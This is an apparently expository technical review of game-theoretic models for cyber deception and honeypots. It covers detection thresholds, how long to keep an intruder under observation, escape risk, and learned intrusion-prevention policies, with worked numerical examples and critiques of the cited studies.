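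The defender misses more spies later. If the lower threshold is exactly 0.007, Wald's inequalities imply that the defender eventually clears between 59% and 70% of spies in the first scenario, a figure that Bao and colleagues do not report. In exchange, it condemns at most about 1 spammer in 800. The defender is acting sensibly given the costs, even though it misses most spies. The threat of detection also leads the spies it misses to attack the file server in only a quarter of periods, when they would attack in every period if nobody were watching.

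The spy could hide even better by attacking the file server less often. With the first scenario's ratios, about five mail-server hits cancel the evidence from one file-server hit, so a spy that attacked the file server in fewer than about 16% of periods would look more and more like a spammer the longer the defender watched. In equilibrium it attacks more often than that, because holding back would sacrifice too much access to the file server. A patient spy that has one valuable target and needs only one successful visit to the file server would have no such reason to hurry, and the model offers little help against it.

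Bao and colleagues show the advantage of deciding after every act only in a handful of numerical scenarios, and they have no general proof. They also found a case where the second version has no equilibrium either, with 1 spy in 100 intruders and a penalty of only 0.1 for a false accusation. Even so, it still seems unwise for a defender to commit in advance to a length of observation that a suspect can discover and exploit.

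### What a decoy changes

The intruder in this game attacks real servers while the defender is still deciding whether it is hostile. Bao and colleagues mention sandboxing, which confines the intruder to an isolated system, as a possible extension, but they don't pursue it. Sandboxing would let the defender require more evidence before clearing anyone, because the intruder would be attacking copies and the defender would only have to maintain the decoy.

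A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Keep the first scenario and the spy's rate of 0.244, but suppose that the defender clears an intruder only when the probability of a spy has fallen to 0.1%. Wald's formulas then give these ranges:

| | Clear at 0.7% | Clear at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Spies that the defender eventually clears | 59–70% | 8–10% |
| Average number of acts before a spammer's case ends | 5–8 | 34–37 |

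Catching those extra spies saves roughly 0.10 to 0.15 per intruder, since only 1 intruder in 100 is a spy. On real servers, spammers alone would do about 0.26 of damage per intruder over the 29 or so extra acts, so the longer watch isn't worthwhile. In a decoy with an upkeep of 0.001 per act, the same acts would add 0.03 in upkeep. A few more false accusations would add about 0.02 at most, so the longer watch is still worthwhile there.

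A spy that knew it faced a more patient defender would probably attack less often, as the spy does in the second scenario, so the defender would need more acts than calculated here to reach the same certainty. The calculation also assumes that the spy treats the copies as real. A suspect that behaves well because it has spotted the decoy will keep adding mail-server hits until the defender clears it.

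The benefit comes from the extra evidence rather than the reduced damage. In the general model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender judges a suspect once, on a fixed set of observations. Neither side's best choice in that model changes if the defender loses less from an attack than the attacker gains. A decoy that the attacker mistook for the real system would reduce the defender's losses, but the defender should still draw the line between hostile and harmless in the same place.

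### What the intruder is after

The defender also needs to know what a hostile suspect is trying to do, because a thief of personal records and a saboteur call for different repairs to the real network. The two can be hard to tell apart at first, since both may start by searching for files. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) describes work in which the defender chooses decoys to identify the type of attacker as early as possible. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar built a system that does this on a single honeypot, described in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020).

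The method extends the Markov decision process. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the defender cannot see the true state, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and revises them after each observation. The interactive version also models what the attacker wants, what it believes about the machine and what it will therefore do next. The defender can then choose a decoy based on how it expects the decoy to affect the attacker's beliefs.

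The attacker has one of three aims: to steal private data, to alter data that a business depends on, or to establish a permanent presence with full control of the machine. It can take nine actions, including searching for either kind of data, looking for a weakness that would give it wider privileges, and leaving. The defender can plant or remove false data of each kind, add known weaknesses, and make the machine misreport the attacker's privileges. Eleven variables describe the situation, which gives 4,608 possible states.

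The defender always sees when an attacker touches a decoy, but it has to infer the attacker's other acts from system logs, where a search for weaknesses can look the same as a search for files. This gives the defender a reason to put out bait. It also has a reason not to put out all the bait at once, because the attackers in this model assume that a machine holds only one kind of valuable data, so a thief who finds bait meant for a saboteur suspects a trap.

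Shinde and colleagues ran 30 simulated trials with a randomly chosen aim in each, and compared the adaptive defender with two passive honeypots:

| Defender | Average length of engagement | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 4.30 steps | The attacker searched, found little and left |
| All decoys and weaknesses in place from the start | 3.26 steps | The attacker finished quickly, or met the wrong kind of data and left |
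| Adaptive | 5.90 steps | The defender watched the first acts, then planted matching bait |

The peer-reviewed version, *Cyber Attack Intent Recognition and Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs* (2021), has slightly different averages (4.42, 2.93 and 5.81 steps) in the same order. The longest engagement was nine steps in both versions.

A longer visit is an ambiguous sign of success, but Shinde and colleagues also measured how much probability the defender placed on the attacker's true aim. The adaptive defender often identified that aim with certainty within six steps. When the attacker searched repeatedly for data, the defender could rule out the aim of a permanent presence. It could tell the other two aims apart only when the attacker downloaded or altered the data.

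In a honeypot the stolen data is worthless, so the defender can wait for the act that shows whether the intruder is hostile. Waiting that long on a production system would be useless, because the defender would learn the intruder's aim only once the crime was complete.

The defender can also recover from a wrong guess. In one run that Shinde and colleagues describe, it first mistook a thief for a saboteur and planted false business data. When later observations did not fit, it replaced that bait with false private records before the attacker noticed anything wrong. This works only if the defender acts faster than the attacker searches, and a swap that the attacker saw would be worse than the original mistake.

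Shinde and colleagues then ran the system on real machines against a scripted attacker that used working exploits on a deliberately vulnerable version of Linux. The adaptive defender again kept the attacker longer and judged its aim better than the passive honeypots did. Its confidence stopped just short of certainty because real logs are harder to interpret than simulated ones.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions strongly favoured the defender. The simulated attackers, and the script on the real machines, followed plans computed from the same model that the defender used to predict them. The defender also knew that the attacker had one of three aims, and assumed that the suspect was hostile. The model's possible types don't include a lost employee or a harmless program, so to judge whether a suspect is hostile, a defender would have to run something like Wald's test first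 or add a harmless type to the model. The 2021 paper mentions experiments against human attackers but leaves the details to a supplement.

The attackers also began with no suspicion that the defender was using decoys. When Shinde and colleagues gave them a belief of only 0.1 that it was, the attackers often left quickly.

A suspect that leaves early gives the defender very little evidence of its intent. In a later simulation using the same framework, *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception* (Shinde and Doshi, 2024) compared a rational attacker with one that had two human biases. The biased attacker did not consider that the machine might be a honeypot, so it took the absence of countermeasures as a sign of a passive defender, and it gave too little weight to later evidence against that view. In 100 simulations of each, the biased attacker stayed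 for an average of 6.26 steps and took all four of its main actions, ending with data manipulation. The rational attacker left after an average of 2.37 steps. Apart from waiting and leaving, it had only searched for files, which a data thief would also have done.

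## How long to keep a suspect that moves between real and decoy systems

Defenders usually expel an intruder as soon as they conclude it is hostile. In *Optimizing the decision to expel attackers from an information system*, Bao and Musacchio (2009) used a Markov decision process to show that always expelling "can be far from optimal". An expelled intruder is likely to try to get back in. If it succeeds, the defender's detector may take a while to find it again, and in the meantime the intruder probably learns about the system faster than the defender learns about the intruder. The better choice depends on how quickly the detector works and how persistent the intruder is. Bao and colleagues later stated the conclusion more modestly, saying that immediate expulsion is not the best response to every type of attacker.

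The cost of expelling an intruder depends on how likely it is to return and how long it would then stay hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder under observation does $1,000 of damage a day, because the defender can block its worst moves, and an undetected one does $5,000 a day. If 80% of expelled intruders get back in and stay hidden for ten days, an expulsion costs $40,000 on average, as much as 40 days of watching. If only 10% return and the detector finds them within two days, it costs at most $1,000 on average, and the defender should expel the intruder unless another day or so of watching would reveal something valuable.

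Waiting can be the least costly choice even for a defender who learns nothing from it. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) describes a system that is running normally, under attack or compromised, with a perfect detector. In each period the defender can wait, try to stop the attack, or reset the whole system. Suppose that an attack begins in 10% of normal periods, does no harm until it succeeds, and has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period it is unopposed. A reset costs 20 and always works. A countermeasure costs 8 per period and stops the attack half the time. By Kreidl's formulas, waiting for the attack to succeed and then resetting the system costs an average of 1.25 per period, compared with 1.41 for using the countermeasure and 1.82 for resetting at the first sign of attack.

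The ranking reverses if the defender cannot reliably undo the damage. When a reset repairs a compromised system only half the time, and each failed attempt adds 100 to the defender's losses, the defender loses 8.2 per period by waiting, 3.1 by using the countermeasure and still 1.82 by resetting early. Journal reviewers rejected the paper in 2010 as too simple, and its model would be a poor guide to any particular network. But the case for waiting probably depends on a reliable reset well beyond this model, and even a reliable reset cannot recover stolen data.

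### A suspect that wanders

Unlike Kreidl's defender, who gains nothing from an attack in progress, the defender in the model of Pawlick and colleagues gains information, but only part of the time. The suspect moves around a network of production systems and honeypots that it cannot tell apart. The defender knows which systems are honeypots, sees every move, and has already concluded that the suspect is hostile. The defender can eject the suspect at any moment but cannot make it move.

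The model has six quantities:

- U is the residual information, the value of what the defender could still learn about the suspect. It starts at a known total, U₀.
- v is the value of the information that the defender gains per unit of time while the suspect is in a honeypot.
- C_H is the cost of running the honeypot per unit of time, written as a negative number.
- C_N is the harm that the suspect does per unit of time on a production system, also negative.
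- p is the probability that the next system the suspect visits is a production system.
- T is the time that the suspect spends on each system before moving on.

The defender can choose its next action knowing only U and whether the suspect is on a real or decoy system. The harm the suspect has already done doesn't affect the choice, because the next action can't change it.

While the suspect is in a honeypot and there is something left to learn, the defender gains v + C_H per unit of time. If v exceeds the running cost, the defender should keep the suspect there until U reaches zero and then eject it, though the suspect may leave before then.

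The only reason to keep a suspect on a production system is that its next stop, or the one after that, may be a honeypot.

### The threshold on a production system

Counting the one it is on now, the suspect visits an average of 1/(1 − p) production systems before it reaches a honeypot. It spends time T on each, so

*expected harm before the next honeypot = T·|C_N| ÷ (1 − p)*

(The bars mean the minus sign is dropped.) The defender should keep the suspect if the expected net value of having it in a honeypot, with U still to learn, is greater than this harm. That value rises with U, so the two are equal at some threshold, ω. The defender keeps the suspect on a production system while U is above ω and ejects it when U is below.

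The simplest case is the one in which a single honeypot stay is long enough to learn everything that remains. Learning U takes a time of U/v, during which the defender gains v + C_H per unit of time, for a net value of U(v + C_H)/v. Setting this equal to the expected harm gives

*ω = T·v·|C_N| ÷ ((v + C_H)(1 − p))*

A full stay yields information worth T·v, so the formula holds only if ω ≤ T·v, which is equivalent to |C_N| ≤ (1 − p)(v + C_H).

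If the harm rate is higher, one stay cannot repay the wait, and the defender has to count on several. The first full stay has a net value of T(v + C_H). Afterwards the suspect moves straight to another honeypot with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it lands on a production system, and since U has by then fallen below the threshold, the defender ejects it. The second stay therefore counts for only 1 − p of its value, the third for (1 − p)², and so on. However much there is to learn, the sum of this series never exceeds T(v + C_H)/p. If the expected harm is at least that large, no amount of residual information justifies the wait, and the defender should eject the suspect from any production system immediately. The condition simplifies to

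*p·|C_N| ≥ (1 − p)(v + C_H)*

The left side is the average harm per unit of time from letting the suspect move between systems, and the right side is the average gain. T no longer appears, so if the suspect moves at a steady pace, that pace doesn't affect whether the gain from following it can ever exceed the harm.

### A worked example

In this example, time is in hours and value is in thousands of dollars, with v = 10, C_H = −2, C_N = −3, p = 0.6, T = 1 and U₀ = 50. A full hour in a honeypot then has a net value of 8. A suspect on a production system will visit 2.5 production systems on average before it reaches a honeypot, causing harm of 7.5. Following it is therefore barely worthwhile. The threshold is 30/3.2, or about 9.4.

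Each full honeypot stay reduces the residual information U by 10, from 50 to 40 and eventually to 10, which is still above the threshold. The defender in this example therefore keeps the suspect until there is nothing left to learn. That takes five hours in honeypots, which yield information worth 50 and have running costs of 10. The suspect spends an average of 1.5 hours on production systems for every hour in a honeypot, so the expected harm is 7.5 hours at 3 per hour, or 22.5. The defender's expected net gain is 17.5.

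A more cautious defender might watch the suspect in honeypots but eject it as soon as it touches a production system. With the same numbers, that policy has an expected value of only about 5.3, because the engagement usually ends before the defender has learned much. A security manager would understandably resist the recommended policy, since it leaves a known intruder on real machines for 7.5 hours on average.

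The defender can also do worse than the average. It takes a net loss if the suspect makes 14 or more production visits before its fifth honeypot stay, which has about a 9% chance of happening. Pawlick and colleagues maximise the expected value, which is reasonable for an organisation that deals with many intruders and can absorb an occasional loss. A hospital or a power company might well prefer to give up some of the 17.5 to avoid that risk.

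The threshold responds sharply to the share of production systems and to the harm rate:

| Share of production systems, p | Harm per hour | Simple formula | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 18.8 | none: always eject |
| 0.6 | 4 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 15.6 | 30.4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 18.8 | none: always eject |

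For thresholds above 10, the amount learned from one full stay, the simple formula gives a value that is far too low. The policy switches to immediate ejection at a share p of about 0.73 or a harm rate of about 5.3. A defender who is unsure whether p is 0.7 or 0.75 therefore can't tell whether to follow a suspect with 20 left to learn or never follow any suspect.

In Pawlick and colleagues' formula, ω rises with p, although they remark that it falls. The formula is right, because with more production systems the suspect takes longer to reach a honeypot, so there has to be more left to learn to make up for the harm. They also describe v as the learning rate in normal systems, where the defender learns nothing, and they treat a residual of 60% of the initial information as if the defender had learned 60%, when it has learned 40%. These errors don't affect the theorem, but a defender who followed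 the remark about p would be most willing to keep a suspect in the networks where keeping it does the most harm.

### A suspect that chooses its own pace

A suspect that cannot recognise honeypots can still decide how quickly to move between systems. Pawlick and colleagues test the policy with a Stackelberg game in which the suspect first commits to the pace, T, that is worst for the defender. The defender then responds with the best policy for that pace.

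Against a suspect that moves extremely fast, the defender can eject it at almost exactly the moment when there is nothing left to learn, and the expected value is

*U₀·(1 + (C_H + C_N·p/(1 − p)) ÷ v)*

In the example this comes to 17.5. A very slow suspect stays on its first system long enough for the defender to learn everything, if that system is a honeypot. If it is a production system, the wait for a honeypot would be too expensive, so the defender ejects the suspect immediately. The expected value is

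*U₀·(1 − p)·(v + C_H) ÷ v*

which is a 40% chance of gaining 40, or 16.

Between the extremes, the value goes up and down because the last honeypot stay is sometimes cut short when the information runs out. Pawlick and colleagues have not proved that these dips never go below both extremes, so they call their worst case an approximation, though it is exact in the example. There, the value stays between about 16.8 and 17.5 for any T up to five hours, then falls to 16 as T reaches about 5.3 hours, when the threshold rises above the initial 50.

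Which extreme is worse depends on the harm rate. In the example the two are equal at a harm rate of 3.2, which is also where the simple formula for ω stops holding. At a rate of 4 the defender's value is 10 against the fast suspect and still 16 against the slow one. The harm rate doesn't appear in the slow suspect's formula at all, since the defender never leaves that suspect on a production system. Hardening the real machines therefore improves the worst case only when the fast mover is the greater problem, but adding honeypots improves both values. (The fast suspect's formula also has a limit. At a harm rate of 6 it gives −5, but by then the defender would be ejecting the suspect from every production system, and the true value is close to zero.)

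The game is zero-sum, meaning the suspect gains whatever the defender loses, so it describes a thief poorly. A thief wants data and would do badly by spending more than five hours on each machine, because the defender would eject it from the first real one. The figure of 16 is better understood as a minimum, and it holds only against a suspect that can choose only a constant pace.

### Five simulated attacks

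Pawlick and colleagues tested their policy on a simulated network of 20 systems. Sixteen were production systems, including routers, wireless access points, a database, and the sensors and controllers of an industrial plant. The other four were honeypots disguised as additional plant control equipment. In the attack path they illustrate, the intruder enters through a wireless access point, passes through three honeypots, and then moves on to two real control components.

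They ran five attacks with random moves and tracked the defender's accumulated gains and losses. The defender gained at first, while there was much to learn. Later, the harm to production systems outweighed the little information left to gain. In three of the five runs, the policy ejected the intruder close to when the defender's total peaked, and in a fourth the defender ended with a gain. One of the three included a long stretch on production systems with heavy losses, so ejecting the intruder near the best moment did not mean that the engagement had gone well.

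Five runs illustrate the policy but don't test it. Pawlick and colleagues report no comparison with immediate ejection or a fixed period of watching, and the simulated intruder follows the same rules as the model. The network also raises a practical difficulty. If the intruder were equally likely to move to any of the 20 systems, p would be 0.8. With the other figures from the worked example, the defender should eject the intruder immediately from any production system. Following the intruder would be worthwhile only with at least seven honeypots beside the 16 real systems. With seven, the threshold would still be high, at 17.6, and with 11 it would be 9.2.

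The defender should therefore decide how many decoys to use together with how long to watch. Mehrani and colleagues choose the two together and find that extra decoys can shorten the time a malicious employee goes undetected, even when eventual detection is already almost certain. However, extra decoys also give innocent employees more to stumble upon. The model of Pawlick and colleagues omits this drawback because it assumes the suspect is hostile, so it makes extra honeypots look better than they would be for a defender who still has doubts.

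### How well the assumptions hold

The policy requires the defender to estimate U, and both underestimates and overestimates lead to losses. In the worked example, a defender who ejects a suspect from a production system with 50 still to learn gives up an expected 14.5. A defender who follows a suspect with nothing left to reveal suffers 7.5 in harm, then loses another 2 by watching it repeat itself in a honeypot for an hour. Overestimates are easier to correct, because a honeypot stay that reveals nothing new is evidence that U is lower than the defender thought.

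Some kinds of information do seem to have a limit. Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, set 2,400 AI agents to attack a simulated industrial controller. They diverted the agents that kept attacking to a copy of it, where many filled in a fake diagnostic form. In the 237 forms from diverted agents, the list of attacking software stopped growing early, at eight entries. The list of targets, meaning the sets of controller settings that agents reported changing, had reached 20 entries and was still growing. All 1,621 forms, including those that agents completed before any diversion, contained nine software entries and 86 targets.

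Dell'Omo and Voltani conclude that each additional captured agent still adds to what the defender knows, but it is doubtful that each addition is valuable. All the agents had the same instructions, to write the highest possible values to every setting they could reach, so the differences between their lists may be mostly due to chance. A defender who counted every new list as new information would overestimate U and keep following suspects for too long. The experiment also concerns capturing more agents, whereas the model's ceiling applies to observing a single suspect for longer.

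In the model, the suspect never works out which systems are decoys. *Modelling the costs and benefits of Honeynets* (2004) assumes instead that the attacker eventually realises where it is, and then usually stops and disappears. There was at least one exception, a group that kept relaying its chat traffic through a honeynet despite knowing that someone was watching. For most suspects, though, how much the defender can learn depends on both how long the deception lasts and how much the suspect has to reveal. The paper also predicts that a given investment will yield much less about sophisticated attackers, who are usually the ones a defender most wants to study.

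If a suspect gets better at avoiding decoys but does not leave, p rises. In the example, an increase from 0.6 to 0.73 would be enough that the defender should stop following the suspect altogether.

The constant pace is probably the least realistic assumption. According to the security company CrowdStrike (2026), criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first system they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The threshold is proportional to T, so if the other figures in the example stay the same, it would be about 4.5 for the average intruder and 0.07 for the fastest. If a defender set the threshold for the fastest intruder and the intruder then slowed to an hour per system, the defender would keep following it until there was almost nothing left to learn, at an expected harm of 7.5 each time it moved from a honeypot to a production system. Nobody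 can weigh up residual information in 27 seconds, so the policy would have to be automatic against intruders that fast.

A suspect may also vary its pace from one system to another. It might stay longest where it finds something worth taking, and a real database may well hold its interest longer than a false one. The derivation is easy to extend to this case. If the suspect spends a time T_N on each production system and T_H in each honeypot, the defender should always eject it from production systems when

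*p·|C_N|·T_N ≥ (1 − p)(v + C_H)·T_H*

In the example, this happens once stays on production systems are about 1.8 times as long as stays in honeypots. It can happen even if the suspect has no idea that some of the systems are decoys and leaves them sooner only because they are a little dull.

This model assumes that ejection is final and carries no penalty, which Bao and Musacchio questioned. If every ejected suspect might return, and the expected damage from its return is always the same, the threshold doesn't change. The defender has to eject the suspect eventually, so it faces the same expected damage whether it acts now or after another three honeypot stays. The possibility of return is a reason to wait only if watching makes a return less likely or less harmful, for instance by showing the defender how the suspect got in. The defender should then count that benefit as part of v. The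 case for waiting is strong at first but soon weakens if ten more minutes would reveal the entry point and ten more hours would only add to a list of the suspect's tools.

Another assumption is that the defender has to wait for the suspect to wander into a honeypot. That wait accounts for all of the harm in the worked example, and some defenders can avoid it. In the experiment by Dell'Omo and Voltani, every command to the controller passed through a gate, which judged it within milliseconds. Once the gate flagged an agent as hostile, it silently sent that agent's later commands to the copy, which accepted them and reported success. None of the 2,400 agents managed to change a setting on the original.

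The gate was only partly responsible for that. It let through 1,427 commands that it classified as harmless or that its rules allowed, and the controller's own range check rejected all of them. Only about a quarter of the agents persisted long enough for the gate to divert them. Still, for a suspect whose commands all pass through one point, diversion is clearly better than following it from machine to machine. Diversion is much harder when an intruder is already running programs on a real server, because the copy would have to include those programs and everything the intruder had seen there.

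Finally, the model assumes that honeypots are harmless, so the defender loses only C_H while a suspect is inside one. A steady risk of escape can be included by adding its expected loss to C_H. In the example, adding 3 per hour would raise the threshold from 9.4 to about 26.

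## How escape risk and running cost change the length of stay

If a suspect can break out of a honeypot, every hour of watching it risks an escape. That risk and the running cost may stay the same from day to day while observers learn less and less, so at some point another day of watching is no longer worth the risk and expense.

### When to stop in a single honeypot

In an invented example, a defender keeps a suspect in one honeypot for t days. Information worth v·e^(−kt) a day comes in, which means that the flow starts at v and falls by the same proportion every day. Watching costs c a day. The suspect escapes with a probability of h a day, and an escape costs L, so the expected loss is hL a day. The defender should stop when another day's information is worth no more than that day's running cost and expected loss:

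*v·e^(−kt) = c + hL*

Solving for the time gives

*t = ln(v ÷ (c + hL)) ÷ k*

With v = 100, k = 0.2, c = 10, h = 0.01 and L = 2,000, the right side of the first equation is 10 + 20 = 30. The daily value of the information falls to 30 on day 6, so the defender should stop then. If h doubles, the right side rises to 50 and the defender should stop after about 3.5 days.

The stopping day is the same whether an escape ends the engagement or the defender repairs the damage and goes on watching, because by that day further watching has no net value left to lose. The gains in this table assume that the defender goes on:

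| Case | Cost and expected loss per day | Day to stop | Net gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 30 | 6.0 | 169 |
| Escape twice as likely | 50 | 3.5 | 77 |
| Escape half as likely | 20 | 8.0 | 239 |
| Running cost doubled | 40 | 4.6 | 117 |
| Information fades half as fast | 30 | 12.0 | 339 |
| No escape, but half the information | 10 | 8.0 | 120 |

With the original figures, a defender who forgot to stop would have lost the whole gain by about day 16.

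The last row roughly corresponds to a decoy simulated by a language model. The intruder has almost nothing to escape from, but it probably reveals less because it cannot really run its tools. If it reveals half as much, the defender should keep it two days longer than on the real machine and will still gain less. The running cost may also rise during the visit. The decoys that Vero and colleagues tested sent the model the entire history with every request, so each reply cost more than the last, which would make the stopping day earlier.

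A stopping day exists only because the flow of information declines. *Modelling the costs and benefits of Honeynets* assumes instead that a suspect unaware of the decoy yields equally valuable information in every unit of time. Under that assumption, if one hour is worth its cost, so is the next, and the defender should keep the suspect until it realises it is in a decoy. The model also includes a start-up cost, which matters when deciding whether to build a honeynet but not when deciding whether to eject a suspect.

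The rule can fail if the flow of information rises again after a lull. An intruder may do nothing for two days and then use a new tool, but a defender who compared only each day's information with that day's cost would have ejected it before then. The risk of escape can also change, for instance when the suspect gains wider privileges on the honeypot, so h has to be the current risk rather than an average over past engagements.

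### A suspect that moves around a honeynet

Huang and Zhu model a suspect that moves between eleven honeypots and can cross into the production system. Their model has thirteen states: one for each honeypot, one for the whole production system, and one for when the suspect has left or been ejected. It is a semi-Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process where the time spent in each state is random. That time can depend on where the suspect is, what the defender does and where the suspect goes next.

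When the suspect arrives at a honeypot, the defender chooses one of four actions:

- eject it
- only record what it does
- engage it a little
- engage it fully, which costs the most but tends to keep the suspect there longer and makes it less likely to cross into production

If the suspect is in the production system, the defender can eject it or try to lure it into the honeynet by deliberately exposing weaknesses there.

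Pawlick and colleagues assume a fixed total of information, whereas Huang and Zhu discount later costs and information at the same constant rate, partly because old intelligence goes stale. Because the discount applies to both, it never turns a honeypot worth running into one worth closing. The best action depends only on where the suspect is, so the defender treats a suspect at the false database the same way on its fiftieth visit as on its first. The model therefore works well for deciding where to engage a suspect, but it has no equivalent of day 6. To get one, the defender would have to include what it has already learned in the model's state.

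### Why full engagement pays in so few places

The value of a stay is the discounted net information from it plus the discounted value of wherever the suspect goes next. For an invented example, suppose that the discount rate is 0.1 an hour and the next honeypot is worth 30. A suspect stays for an average of 5 hours if the defender only records and 20 hours if it engages fully, and is equally likely to leave at any moment. Then

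*value = (r + 30 ÷ s) ÷ (0.1 + 1 ÷ s)*

where r is the net value of the information per hour and s is the average stay in hours.

| | r = 6 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | 20 + 20 = 40 | 6.7 + 20 = 26.7 |
| Engage fully | 40 + 10 = 50 | 13.3 + 10 = 23.3 |

In each sum, the first number is the information from this stay and the second is the value of moving on. At the richer honeypot, full engagement is worthwhile if it costs less than 10 extra. At the poorer one, it does harm even if it is free, because it delays the suspect's move to somewhere more useful.

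Huang and Zhu's numerical results fit this pattern. Their simulated attacker mainly wants the database but is also interested in the sensors. Full engagement is worthwhile only at the fake database. The three honeypots bordering the production system offer no more to learn than the others, but the defender still engages the attacker a little there to draw it away from production or keep it from crossing over.

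Under this policy, a suspect that starts in the production system eventually spends 91% of its time in the honeynet, including 41% at the false database. It spends the other 9% in the production system, or nearly three days of a month-long engagement. These shares assume that the suspect never leaves for good. If it had even a small constant chance of doing so, it would eventually leave, and its long-run share of time anywhere in the network would be zero.

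The suspect takes 20.7 time units on average to get from the production system to the false database, and the probability that it arrives within that time is 0.63. Huang and Zhu use this probability to measure how efficiently the defender attracts the suspect, but it is of little use for judging the policy. If an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the probability that it happens within its average waiting time is always 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The average of 20.7 is more informative. If the wait does follow that pattern, about one suspect in seven takes more than twice the average time and stays on real systems until it reaches the false database.

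Huang and Zhu also varied how often attempts to lure the suspect out of production fail. The defender's expected value hardly changed until the failure rate reached about 90%, which they take as a sign that the policy is robust. But the suspect's share of time in production rose markedly once the rate passed 50%, an increase that the expected value alone would not reveal.

### Weighing escape against information

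Huang and Zhu plot the value of having a suspect at the false database against both the probability that it crosses into production from one of the three bordering honeypots and the reward for watching it. The value falls as escape becomes more likely and rises as the reward grows.

A small increase in the probability of escape does the most damage when escape is rare and the suspect is valuable. If suspects rarely escape a honeynet, its defender should therefore worry more about a small lapse in containment than a defender whose suspects already escape often.

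In Huang and Zhu's scenario, the reward affects the value more than the escape probability does, so they recommend less restrictive engagement and accept a small risk of escape in return for more information. Applying that advice to another network without checking the numbers would be unwise, because their surface describes a suspect at the false database. That database does not border on the production system, so any escape is at least one move away and discounting reduces its effect on the value. The result also depends on the harm they assign to an escape. In the single-honeypot example, doubling the escape probability brings the stopping day forward by 2.5 days when the harm is set at 2,000, but by less than a day (from day 10.6 to day 9.8) when it is set at 200. The lower figure may well suit a university department studying common malware, but it almost certainly doesn't suit a power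 company.

### Learning the policy by trial

A real defender doesn't know how likely a suspect is to move, how long it will stay or what watching it will yield. Huang and Zhu therefore let the defender learn by trial, with a method called Q-learning. The defender keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each place. After every stay it revises the estimate for the action it took:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward from the stay + discounted value of the best action in the next place)*

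The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest experience changes the estimates. If α shrinks too fast, later experience has little effect, and if it shrinks too slowly, the estimates swing with every new stay. In Huang and Zhu's demonstration, α is 1 for the first try of an action, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, which makes the estimate a plain average. The defender usually takes the action that looks best, but in one step out of five it picks at random to keep trying actions it might have underrated.

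Averaged over 100 simulated runs, the estimate of one such value reached the correct figure after about 400 steps, where a step is one stay on one system. If a suspect moved every half hour, 400 steps would take more than eight days, and the defender would have acted at random in about 80 of those steps. A single defender's estimate would also fluctuate more than the average over 100 runs.

Learning like this on live suspects is dangerous because a random action, such as relaxing control at a bordering honeypot, could let a real intruder into the production system. Huang and Zhu suggest SARSA, a more conservative method. Q-learning assumes that the defender will act as well as it can from the next step on, whereas SARSA uses the action the defender actually takes next, even if it is random. SARSA therefore learns to avoid places where a random action would do serious harm.

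Samples are also scarce. In a simulation, the defender can place the attacker anywhere and replay the same moment many times, but a real intruder can't be sent back to the false database to see what it would have done under full engagement. The intruder may also leave at any time, or change its methods before the defender has learned them. Even Wagener's Heliza, which had only a few responses to choose from, needed about 25 live intruders before it did better than an ordinary honeypot. Huang and Zhu propose pooling experience from attackers who behave alike, which seems sensible for common criminals but is little help with an unusual intruder.

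The choice of reward also affects the length of stay. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) describes RASSH as an influential early system that learned to manipulate remote-login sessions to make them last as long as possible. Ejecting a suspect never increases that reward.

### Thresholds learned on emulated networks

A defender can avoid the danger by learning on a copy of the network. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, built a virtual copy of a network with 31 components, including servers, a gateway and an intrusion detector, and ran scripted attacks on it alongside traffic from simulated customers. Their defender cannot see the intruder, but every 30 seconds it receives counts of severe alerts, milder alerts and login attempts, and uses them to calculate the probability that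 an intrusion is under way. It can take up to three measures, which it must use in this order: revoke user certificates, block the addresses that the detector has flagged, and close the gateway to everyone.

The best policy is provably a set of thresholds, provided that higher counts always point more strongly to an intrusion. The defender should take the next measure when the probability of an intrusion passes that measure's threshold, and later measures never have lower thresholds than earlier ones. Closing the gateway, which also cuts off the customers, therefore requires the most certainty.

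In this model, a defender that looks only one step ahead acts too early. The defender earns 1 for each period of service, loses 10 for each period of intrusion, and earns 12.5 for stopping an intrusion if a single measure is enough to stop it. Based on the current period's rewards alone, it should act once the probability of an intrusion exceeds 4.4%. But the final measure ends the service, and the intrusion starts after an average of 100 periods, so acting on a false alarm can lose many periods of service. Hammar and Stadler searched for a good single threshold to use as a comparison and settled on 75%.

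Their program finds the thresholds by shifting all of them slightly at random, simulating one attack with the shift and one with the opposite shift, and then moving towards whichever did better. It trained on 10,000 simulated attacks, which took about four hours. Hammar and Stadler then tested the policies on the virtual network, with real commands and logs. The policies stopped nearly all intrusions, rarely acted before one had begun, and performed almost as well as an ideal defender who knew exactly when the intrusion started. They did somewhat worse against the two more skilled attackers.

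*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) describes policies that use alert counts directly, without calculating a probability. They usually stop when the total exceeds about 130 alerts. The threshold is higher for a noisy attacker than for a stealthy one, so a defender who prepared for the wrong attacker would act at the wrong time.

Hammar and Stadler recorded 21,000 periods, or 175 hours, on the virtual network and used the measured alert frequencies in their simulation. The unskilled attacker's alerts were easy to distinguish from those caused by ordinary traffic. The other two attackers' alerts mostly overlapped with ordinary ones, so most observations had a likelihood ratio close to 1. A researcher inventing the parameters could easily have made the skilled attackers much too visible. Hammar and Stadler still chose the rewards and the rate of intrusions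 by hand, and their attackers followed a fixed script whatever the defender did.

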